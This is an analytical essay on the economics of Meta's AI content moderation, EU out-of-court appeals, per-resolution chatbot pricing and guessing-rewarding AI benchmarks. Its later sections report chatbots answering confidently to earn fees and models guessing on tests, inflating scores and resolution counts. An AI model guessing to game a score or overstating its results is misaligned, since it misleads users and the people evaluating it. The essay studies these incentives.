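Someone who sees 200 posts a day would have seen such a post about once every eight days in late 2024 and once every two or three days by mid-2026. Meta also reported an increase in the second quarter of 2025 and attributed it to changes it had made to reduce mistakes. The new policy therefore let more violent material through, but because the labelling also changed, it is impossible to say how much of the threefold rise the policy caused.

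Prevalence also depends on Meta's rules. Meta loosened those on hateful conduct in January 2025, so posts that it now permits no longer count towards it. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The group may define hateful comments more broadly than Meta does, so its finding doesn't directly contradict Meta's figures.

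### Checking every removal

Meta could instead have people confirm each removal. At $1 per review, and with one removal in eleven wrong, this would cost about $11 per mistake prevented, assuming the reviewers were always right. Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a news aggregator's summary, reports at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and at least 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's stated accuracy rates imply that the two services removed around 490 million items that quarter. Checking removals at that volume would take about 20,000 full-time moderators and cost $2 billion a year, roughly 1% of Meta's revenue.

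Many deleted comments are probably worth less than $11 to the people who wrote them, but a deleted account can be someone's livelihood. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another. Half an hour of a moderator's time would have cost about $25, far less than the loss of a business. But Meta's revenue is less than $60 a year per daily user, so it has little financial reason to spend that much on an average account.

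More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. In March, Meta had promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and EU law forbids platforms from deciding such appeals by automated means alone. Yet Constantin reports that an automated system rejected Hanson's appeal. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times asked about. This is a reasonable defence of the newer models, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed to correct the mistakes.

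### Meta's case for the newer models

Meta says its LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. In an early test on sexual solicitation, AI found twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system caught 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed. The new models also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the previous systems covered about 80 languages. Meta says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and uses it only once it consistently performs better than the current method.

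Some results outside these tests are consistent with them. Nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta credits to LLMs. Mistaken removals on Instagram fell from as much as 13% of removals to about 8% while Meta was introducing the new models, though other changes may have contributed.

An average improvement of 13% doesn't establish that AI should replace people on the hardest cases. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call more than one time in ten. If reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a model that makes 13% fewer makes 87. But suppose 40 of those 87 mistakes fall among 100 cases the model is unsure about, and people would get only 25 of those 100 cases wrong. Sending just those cases to people would reduce the total to 72 mistakes. We can't tell from Meta's published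 averages whether such a group of cases exists.

Human reviewers also supply the examples that the models learn from. Meta trained its LLMs on reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Each review therefore has some value beyond the post being reviewed, especially when it involves new slang or a new type of scam. A company that compares only the immediate costs of a person and a model will overlook this value and may employ too few reviewers.

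Software can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company was introducing them too quickly and with too little oversight. Meta rejects that criticism.

Outsiders can check individual decisions, as the Oversight Board does, and count posts they find offensive, but they can't calculate Meta's error rate without a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave posts alone. Meta has built a new system for measuring accuracy and the performance of its reviewers, but the Oversight Board noted that the company had yet to share its data. Meta also said in March that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same harmful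 posts as the AI that moderates, the published figures would understate how common those posts are.

### Liability for each kind of mistake

The share of the loss that a platform bears depends partly on where the user lives and on which way the mistake goes.

| Place | Harmful post left up | Acceptable post removed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Section 230, a 1996 law, blocks most lawsuits over what users post. Exceptions include federal crimes, and platforms must remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech protect most removals |
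| European Union | A platform can become liable for illegal content if it knows about it and doesn't act quickly. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover | The same fines can apply if a platform doesn't explain removals or handle complaints properly |
| United Kingdom | Fines under the Online Safety Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Platforms must take free expression into account and let users complain |

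In the United States, the fear of losing users and advertisers is therefore the main financial reason to catch most harmful posts. In Europe, the largest possible fines on Meta would be roughly $12 billion in the EU and $20 billion in Britain, based on its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. But regulators impose them for inadequate systems, so one more missed post adds almost nothing to the risk. Fines affect staffing only if a company believes that having too few moderators makes a fine more likely. For example, if more reviews would remove a 5% yearly chance of a $2 billion fine, Meta would have reason to spend up to $100 million a year on them, enough for 100 million reviews at $1 each.

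European law also penalises platforms for mishandling either reports of illegal content or appeals against removals. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram had made it too difficult to do both. A platform that deleted everything users reported would still have to let people contest the removals.

The threat of fines hasn't prevented job cuts in Europe. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that cuts in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers and that the companies have moved part of the work elsewhere. The cuts might have been deeper without the threat of fines, so they don't prove that liability has no effect. Moderators outside Europe can also review posts shown to European users, so closing a centre in Barcelona doesn't necessarily mean fewer reviews for those users.

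The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish the number of moderators they have for each official EU language and an estimate of how often their automated systems are wrong. In the first such reports, in 2023, YouTube listed 16,974 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and X 2,294. These companies are subject to the same law, so such large differences suggest that the size and type of service, management choices and counting methods affect the reported numbers more than liability does. The language counts are a poor basis for comparing continents, because a Spanish-speaking moderator may review posts from Mexico as well as Spain, and American law requires no matching report.

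Error rates are also hard to compare. Meta has based its European figure on the share of automated removals that it later reversed. Like overturn rates in Medicare Advantage, that share depends on how many people appeal and how the company handles their appeals. Meta's worldwide accuracy figure, which it publishes voluntarily, doesn't separate European users from American ones. Testing whether liability makes moderation more reliable would require the same reviewers to judge random samples of European and American posts, including posts that Meta left up.

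## Europe's rule that platforms pay for outside appeals

In the European Union, someone who thinks a platform wrongly removed a post or left one up can ask an independent body to review the decision, and the platform pays nearly all of the cost. Patients who challenge a health insurer usually bear the burden of the appeal. The European rule moves that burden to the party that made the decision, which should give platforms a reason to have people check more doubtful cases. The effect so far is probably tiny, because so few mistakes lead to a dispute that the rule appears to add only about one cent to what an average wrong removal costs Meta.

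### Two rights of appeal

Both rights come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Council of the EU, 2022). Article 20 lets users complain to the platform itself, free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. They can contest a removed post, a suspended account or a loss of advertising income, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform left it up. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". But the article sets no minimum time per case, so a platform could argue that a quick human signature is enough.

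Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, but its decision binds neither of them. Users can also go to court at any stage, and a court's judgment binds the platform.

If the outside body sides with the user, the platform pays all the fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, it still pays its own fee, and the user owes it nothing unless the body finds that the user clearly acted in bad faith. The body can charge users a nominal fee at most, and its fee for platforms must not exceed its own costs.

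### A photographer's dispute

In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The case appears in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre is a certified body in Dublin that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.

A user fills in a short form. Staff check that the centre handles that kind of dispute, then ask the platform for the content and give it 30 days to respond. If the platform sends the content, a reviewer compares the platform's decision with its own rules. In one case, a photographer had blurred a model's nipples, in line with Meta's rules, so the centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

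If the platform sends nothing, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging the content. If the disputed post is still online, staff may instead follow the user's link and review it.

Decisions took 65 days on average. The legal limit is 90 days, which a body can double for highly complex disputes. After two months, a user may no longer care about restoring a post on current news, but may still want a suspended account back.

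The centre no longer charges users. When it launched in 2024, it charged them €5, refundable if they won, and charged platforms €95 per case, according to NTD's *European Body Set Up to Resolve Disputes With TikTok, YouTube, and Facebook*. The platform fee is nearly a hundred times the roughly one dollar that an ordinary review costs Meta, but an outside reviewer can spend much longer on a case. ADR Center, an Italian body, allows up to two hours of professional work for a simple case, according to its price list, *Service Fees*.

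### What the overturn rates measure

The centre received more than 24,000 disputes during the year, and about 12,400 were eligible for review. By the end of March 2026 it had decided about 10,300.

| Subject of the dispute | Decisions | Content reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Post left up | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
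| Account suspended | About 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed. As with appeals against health insurers, this rate can't be applied to decisions that nobody disputed. Campaign groups also choose which cases to bring. Three groups that monitor hate speech, based in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up and won 68% of them. Everyone else won about 58% of theirs.

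Default decisions make the platforms' error rate even more uncertain. The share of all decided disputes that involve a mistake could range from 17%, if the platforms were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one. YouTube rejected the centre's first findings, published in October 2025, because the centre had not reviewed all the content in question, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. That is a fair criticism of the statistics, but the centre can't review deleted posts that platforms don't send.

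In its next report, which covers the year to September 2026, the centre found that platforms were leaving up scams that broke their own rules, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026). According to its earlier report, the centre had overturned 36 of 45 decisions to leave up suspected scams.

### When extra review would pay for itself

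Suppose a platform removes 1,100 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong, which is close to the error rate Meta reports for Facebook. Having a person check every removal at €1 per review would cost €1,100 and, if the reviewers were always right, prevent all 100 mistakes. Without the check, each mistake that reached a dispute body would cost the platform €95.

| Wrong removals that reach a dispute body | Fees avoided by checking | Cost of checking |
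|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | €0.95 | €1,100 |
| 1 in 100 | €95 | €1,100 |
| 12 in 100 | €1,140 | €1,100 |
| 50 in 100 | €4,750 | €1,100 |

The extra review therefore saves the platform money only if at least 12 of the 100 wrongly treated users would have gone to a dispute body. In general, the break-even share of these users is the cost of a review divided by the product of the fee and the share of checked decisions that are wrong.

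The actual share is far lower. Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply at least 52.7 million wrong removals worldwide. Assuming a tenth of them affected people in the EU, that is about 21 million a year at that rate. The Appeals Centre received around 2,000 eligible disputes about removed posts in a year across all six platforms, which is fewer than one for every 10,000 of Meta's mistakes. Other certified bodies also take such disputes, but even if the total were ten times as high, the share would be about one in 1,000.

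Changing the other numbers makes much less difference. Doubling the fee would lower the break-even point from 12 in 100 to 6 in 100. If software could pick out a group of removals that were wrong half the time, the break-even point would be about 2 in 100. Both break-even points are still hundreds of times higher than one in 10,000.

Under the Act, a dispute body can't charge more than its costs, so a regulator can't make up for the rarity of disputes by charging much more for each one. For the average mistake to cost Meta €10, a dispute would have to cost €100,000.

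Organised complaints can change the result for particular kinds of post. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. At €95 each, 300 disputes would cost Meta €28,500, enough to pay people to check 28,500 comments at €1 each. If Meta expected this after every big match, it might save money by paying for extra reviewers on those nights.

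### Charging the decider in a laboratory

In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) tested a similar rule on 148 students at Tilburg University. One player acted as the platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. A "yes" stood for taking content down and cost the other player, the creator, four tokens. The platform player could lose earnings for wrongly keeping content up, but not for wrongly removing it. By the second half of the game, platform players were wrong 42% of the time, and 72% of their mistakes were wrongful removals.

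Creators in another group could appeal to an outside body, which the experimenters programmed to always be right. An appeal cost the creator five tokens. If it succeeded, the platform player had to reverse the decision and pay, and the creator received eight tokens. Wrongful removals fell until the two kinds of mistake were almost equally common, and final decisions became more accurate. Most of the improvement came from creators contesting mistakes. The platform players' first decisions improved only on the easier mazes.

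This is good evidence that charging the decider can work if people appeal. But the players had a stronger remedy than Article 21 offers. The appeal body's decisions were binding, every creator knew about it, and the platform player paid only after losing. Outside the laboratory, creators often contest fewer than 1% of removals, according to research that Fiala and Husovec cite.

Under Article 21, a platform pays the fee whether it wins or loses, so in effect it pays for each dispute rather than for each mistake. It can reduce its bill by making fewer mistakes, but also by making the dispute bodies hard to find.

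### The platforms' objections

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies. At €95 each, all of the Appeals Centre's decisions for the year would cost about €980,000. Even if Meta paid for all of them, that would be about three minutes of its revenue. The fee could matter more to smaller companies, although the Act exempts the smallest.

Some platforms reverse a decision after a case has begun and then refuse to pay. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by a group of certified dispute bodies, argues that these platforms still owe fees for the work already done, though a body may adjust the amount. Waiving the fee entirely would encourage platforms to correct mistakes quickly once a user complains, but would give them less reason to avoid mistakes in the first place.

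The rules could also attract weak or opportunistic claims, since users risk almost nothing. Nearly half of the disputes sent to the Appeals Centre were ineligible, and the centre found that the platform was right in 41% of those it reviewed. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, told NTD that the original €5 fee was meant to stop people "gaming or abusing" the system. The centre has since dropped the fee. The ODS Network says its members' data show no worrying pattern of abuse. The Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

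The third objection is that different bodies may reach different decisions. *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, points out that the Act requires "necessary" expertise without defining it, so national regulators may apply different standards. Users can choose which body hears their dispute, and the bodies depend on fees, so one that often sided with users could attract more business.

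There are some safeguards against this. The *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, reports that staff pay at the centre doesn't depend on how many disputes they handle or who wins. The regulator also checks the centre's fees against its costs. It was satisfied that the centre was independent of Meta, although its start-up money came from a trust that Meta had created. The centre's income still depends on the number of disputes, however. Sending the same sample of cases to several bodies would show how consistent they are.

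### Missing content and ignored decisions

A platform can prevent a real review of a deleted post or suspended account by not sending the content to the dispute body. Meta sent it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The dispute bodies say platforms also owe fees for decisions made by default, without the content. But a platform that doesn't respond saves the staff time needed to find the content, and it can ignore the decision.

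Platforms give several reasons for refusing to take part. Some say they suspended a user for "behaviour" rather than for anything the user posted, which would put the case outside Article 21. The ODS Network accepts this reason for behaviour such as spreading malware, but not when the suspension followed a series of posts that broke the rules. Other platforms say there is no dispute once a penalty has expired. In one of the network's examples, a platform removed a post about a candidate five days before an election, restored it two days after the vote, and then refused to take part because the restriction was over.

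Winning an appeal often has no effect. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three hate-speech groups, and knew of only a few that platforms had carried out. In the football case, it reviewed 20 of the racist comments and found that Meta should remove them all, but several were still online when it published its report.

### Proposals in 2026

On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

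Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are also discussing recommendations for outside appeals. The ODS Network wants platforms to tell users about the dispute bodies whenever they announce a decision, and to give each case a number so staff can find the content. It also wants platforms to carry out the bodies' decisions unless they have a compelling reason not to, and to explain any refusal.

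Better information for users would raise the share of wrong removals that they dispute, which matters most in the example, but the dispute bodies might not be able to handle the extra cases. If users disputed 1% of Meta's estimated 21 million wrong removals a year, that would make 210,000 disputes, about 17 times the number of eligible cases the Appeals Centre received. The Irish regulator already allows the centre to cap its intake temporarily if it can't keep up. Even 1% would be far below the 12% at which checking every removal pays for itself.

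The patterns that disputes reveal may influence platforms more than the fees do. The centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed for digiQ, the Slovak group. Most involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed. This suggests where platforms need more human reviewers. The centre has given the Commission examples from digiQ's cases, and the Commission can fine a platform far more than €95 if it fails to deal with a widespread problem.

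## Chatbots paid or graded for answering

European platforms pay a fee when a user takes a dispute to an outside reviewer, and vendors of customer service chatbots often lose a fee when a customer reaches a human. Several vendors charge a dollar or two for each conversation their software resolves and usually nothing for one it hands over. This gives them a financial reason to let the chatbot try however unsure it is, just as the WISeR companies have a financial reason to favor denials because they earn nothing from approvals. Most tests that developers use to compare AI models create a similar incentive, because a model scores nothing for admitting that it doesn't know and might score a point by guessing.

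### When a conversation counts as resolved

*Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products charged for outcomes, up from 18% six months earlier. In customer service, the outcome is usually a resolved conversation. But customers often leave without saying whether the chatbot helped, so each vendor needs a rule for whether to count those conversations as resolved.

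Intercom publishes the rules for its chatbot, Fin, in Sher's help article *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Salesforce explained its rules to Martin, who reports them in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Tutova (2026) reports Zendesk's prices in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its*, and a Zendesk support page gives the company's rules. Sierra agrees the criteria with each customer, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*.

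| Vendor | Price per resolution | If the customer goes silent | If a human takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | Charges if Fin's last message was an answer | Usually free, but charges for handoffs that the buyer built into a procedure |
| Zendesk | $1.50 in advance, $2 otherwise | Charges after 72 hours if an AI check finds the problem solved | Free |
| Salesforce | $2 | Charges after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone | Free, unless the customer's last feedback was positive |
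| Sierra | Negotiated | Depends on the contract | Usually free |

Intercom counts a conversation as a resolution when a frustrated customer reads a useless answer and leaves, or asks for a person, gets a request for more details and gives up. It removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Salesforce can't tell a satisfied customer from one who has gone to a competitor. Its executive Prasad Raje told Martin that when someone closes the tab, "we have no visibility into why or what they do next".

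Zendesk's check is stricter, because a language model reads the conversation and Zendesk doesn't charge if the model finds the problem unsolved. But since May 2026, the resolution rate Zendesk reports to buyers has also included conversations that fail the check if the customer simply stops replying. If 500 of 1,000 conversations pass the check, 200 fail it but end this way, and 300 go to humans, the reported rate is now 70% instead of 50%. A manager with a target for that rate could meet it with answers that Zendesk doesn't consider good enough to charge for.

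### Three ways to charge

A vendor that charges per resolution is paid for every answer the customer accepts but not for most handoffs. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a flat $2 per conversation as another option. That price is the same whether the chatbot solves the problem or passes it to a human after one message, so the vendor has no reason to avoid handoffs. It has a slight reason to hand over early, since a short conversation uses less computing power.

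Other vendors charge per seat, meaning for each employee who uses the software. Sierra argues that these vendors have a conflict of interest, because buyers with a better chatbot need fewer human agents and therefore fewer seats. Sierra competes with such vendors, but the logic is sound. The effect per conversation is small, though. If a seat costs $125 a month and an agent handles 1,000 chats a month, each chat that goes to a human is worth about 12 cents to the vendor, far less than the 99 cents that Intercom can earn when its chatbot handles the chat instead.

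In November 2026 Zendesk introduced a plan with unlimited seats, which is now in early access. Tutova reports that prices start at $0.99 for each issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both". The vendor no longer loses its fee when a person steps in, but the buyer has to pay both the fee and its own employee. Zendesk also evaluates the outcomes itself, so it decides which ones it can charge for.

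The vendor designs the model and its usual behaviour, but the buyer can also influence the threshold by adding rules for when to hand over to a human. Intercom charges nothing for a handoff under a general escalation rule but $0.99 for the same handoff inside a procedure, so a careful buyer would use the general rule where possible.

### An answer with a 60% chance of being right

ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* puts the average cost of an inbound call at $7.20, 23% more than a web chat. A chat with a human therefore costs about $5.85, nearly six times Intercom's fee.

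Suppose Fin is 60% sure of an answer and a human would certainly be right. If Fin is wrong, half of the customers return to the conversation and get a human, and Intercom removes its charge. The other half leave with the wrong answer, which causes a loss of $25. The company that bought the chatbot bears $5 of that in lost business, and the customer bears the other $20. (The return rate and the losses are invented.)

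| Who | Fin answers | A human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Earns $0.79 | Earns nothing |
| The company | Pays $2.96 | Pays $5.85 |
| The company and customer together | Lose $6.96 | Lose $5.85 |

Intercom and the company both do better if Fin answers, although the company and its customers together would do better with a human. With these numbers, the company would let Fin answer whenever Fin's confidence was above about 1%. A failed attempt costs the company little, because a customer who comes back costs the same $5.85 as one who went straight to a human. If the customer's loss is counted too, the confidence threshold should be about 67%.

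If we ignore the cost of running the model, Intercom would gain from answering at any level of confidence. A stricter check for silent customers would reduce that gain but not reverse it, since a wrong answer would still earn at least as much as a handoff. Intercom would have a reason to hand a chat to a human only if mistakes cost it money. For example, if it had to pay for the human chat whenever a customer came back, its best confidence threshold for answering would be about 71%, close to the right one.

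Running costs give vendors some reason to have their chatbots stop early. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 when it set the price at $0.99, though Fin has since become profitable. Gartner (2026), a research firm, predicts that an AI resolution will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost, because data-centre costs will rise, questions will become more complex and vendors will need to make a profit. In *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), Sierra expects the cost of AI itself to keep falling. If Gartner is right, many companies will send more cases to people simply because people are cheaper.

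### Checking the vendor's count

Buyers can inspect the conversations they pay for. Zendesk shows which category each conversation fell into and why, Intercom lists every conversation it charged for, and Salesforce can provide full transcripts if a buyer disputes the bill. These records mainly help buyers check whether the vendor followed its own rules. To find out whether the answers were right, buyers would have to compare a sample of answers with their own policies and the customers' accounts.

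Repeat contacts are better evidence of failure, but only if the buyer links them to the earlier attempt. ContactBabel found that a quarter of callers had already tried and failed to solve their problem online. Intercom's refund covers customers who return to the same conversation, so it may not cover someone who gives up on Fin and phones instead. The company would then pay $0.99 for the failed answer and $7.20 for the call. *Voice AI in the Contact Centre* reports that 25% of emails and web chats end up with a human agent. A company that keeps separate chat and phone records could count many of those chats as successes.

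A vendor whose chatbot annoys people can also lose the buyer's business. Sierra says charging for outcomes strengthens this pressure, since poor results directly reduce its income. But the buyer has to notice the poor results first, and its customers may leave without saying why.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how a firm can change course even when no outside vendor sets its threshold. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, or about $1.45 per conversation at the first month's volume.

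In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, which Klarna estimated was doing the work of more than 850 employees by late 2025. Klarna hasn't published error rates from before and after the change, so the episode is evidence of what its managers came to believe rather than a measurement of quality. It does suggest that satisfaction scores and repeat inquiries from the first month may not reveal problems that matter later.

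### A refund of 650 Canadian dollars

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a small sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's employees later said the airline didn't allow this.

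Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, disagreed. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. Interest and fees brought the total to about C$812, or US$600. *A Word of Caution*, from the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. This makes little difference to the principle, since the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website.

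Moffatt's conversation would probably have counted as a resolution under most of the contracts above. The answer sounded helpful, and Moffatt left and bought a ticket. Nothing in the transcript alone would have led a language model to reject the resolution.

The threat of such claims is too weak to justify much human review. Sending a question to a human instead of Fin costs an extra $4.86, so avoiding a $600 payout would justify the expense only if more than about one question in 125 led to a successful claim. If the chatbot answered 5% of questions wrongly and one in 50 of the customers it misled won a claim, only one question in 1,000 would lead to a successful claim. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing his refund, and few people would do that for a refund of this size. Correcting the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares would be far cheaper than having people answer every question about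 them, and a company can insure against some of the mistakes that remain.

### Faster work and longer queues

Mistakes that nobody notices at first can return as work for human staff. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how this can lengthen queues even while the average time per case falls. In their model, an AI system drafts a reply and a person checks it. If an error escapes the check, the same team has to correct it later. The human time spent on a case is:

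**T = r + M R**

Here r is the time spent checking the draft, M is 1 if an error goes unnoticed and 0 otherwise, and R is the time needed to correct that error.

In the paper's example, a case takes an hour on average without AI. With AI, each check takes half an hour, and 15% of cases need corrections that average about two hours and 20 minutes. The average falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more. Most cases take half an hour and a few take far longer, which holds up everyone behind them. For a team that can do one hour of work per hour, the average wait before work on a case begins is:

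**wait = λ q / [2(1 − λ m)]**

The arrival rate λ is the number of cases per hour, m is the average human time per case, and q is the average of the square of that time. Squaring gives the rare long cases a large influence. If one case arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes without AI to 42 with it. If nine arrive every ten hours, the wait falls from almost five hours to just over three, because a nearly overloaded team benefits more from the lower average time per case. AI shortens the average wait once more than about 0.76 cases arrive per hour.

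The harm in the quieter setting is modest. A case takes about 93 minutes, including the wait and the work, with or without AI. The model also treats a correction as part of one long job, whereas a real customer may act on a wrong answer for days before anyone corrects it. The model's more useful lesson for managers is to include corrections when they measure how much time AI saves. In this example, AI would save no human time if an error escaped the check in more than about 21% of cases.

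Like Wang and Rachev in their study of deferral, Bartolucci and Vivo find that busy reviewers should check fewer cases. In one comparison, when risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, the level of risk that justifies a check rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore let more doubtful drafts through just when there are more of them. A company that cuts its staff after introducing AI could put its reviewers in this position, while a chatbot vendor paid per resolution would pay nothing for the corrections.

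### The right to reach a human

Some governments have decided that customers, rather than companies, should choose when a human takes over. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies and essential services ask for a human. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Its main duties apply from late December 2026. Since June 2026, an EU directive has given consumers a right to human help when they buy financial services through chatbots and similar tools. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI and transfer callers to a US-based human on request.

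Gartner predicts that rules of this kind will increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. If humans already handle 400 of every 1,000 chats, a 30% increase would give them another 120. At an extra $4.86 each, those 120 would add about $580 in costs, or 58 cents for each of the 1,000 chats.

A right to a human corrects one distortion but can lead customers to ask for a human too often, because they only have to wait and don't pay the agent's wages. ContactBabel reports an average wait of 74 seconds for a call, which costs 41 cents if the customer's time is worth $20 an hour. In the earlier example, a customer who knew the risks would ask for a human whenever the chatbot had more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. The company and customer together would be better off accepting a risk of up to about a third. Gartner warns that companies without enough staff would leave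 customers waiting a long time, which would discourage them from using the right.

### Tests that reward a guess

A general-purpose chatbot often has no human to hand a question to, so it can only answer or abstain. Abstaining can still be useful to a business with experts who can take the question. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tested handing questions to a human on a set of 500 difficult maths questions, treating longer reasoning by the model as a sign of doubt. Passing 7.5% of the questions to a human cut the error rate of the model Qwen3 from about 3% to 1% on the rest. The method didn't work for OpenAI's o3, and the paper assumed that the human was always right.

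In 1,000 such questions, the model would decline to answer 75. It would have answered about 19 of those wrongly and 56 correctly. A business might be willing to pay for about four human answers to avoid each mistake. But on a test that counts an abstention as a failure, the model's score would fall from about 97% to 92%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that tests that reward guessing help to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. Some errors arise when a model first learns from text, because it can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from other facts. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know. But developers choose models partly by their test scores, and nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, guessing a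 birthday gives a model a one in 365 chance of a point that it couldn't get by abstaining.

The paper's remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses w points, a model that is right with probability p can expect:

**score from answering = p − w(1 − p)**

Answering is worthwhile when p, the chance of being right, is above w/(1 + w), where w is the number of points lost for a mistake. To set a threshold of t, the examiner should therefore subtract t/(1 − t) points for each mistake.

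| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Threshold for answering | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model was slightly better, though it made almost three times as many mistakes. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point for each mistake would have reversed the ranking.

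In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A model that always abstains scores zero, and at launch only three models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored about 13 out of a possible 100, answering roughly 54% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. In February 2026, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about the same share right but only around 23% wrong, because it abstained far more often. A test that measured only accuracy would have scored the two models about the same.

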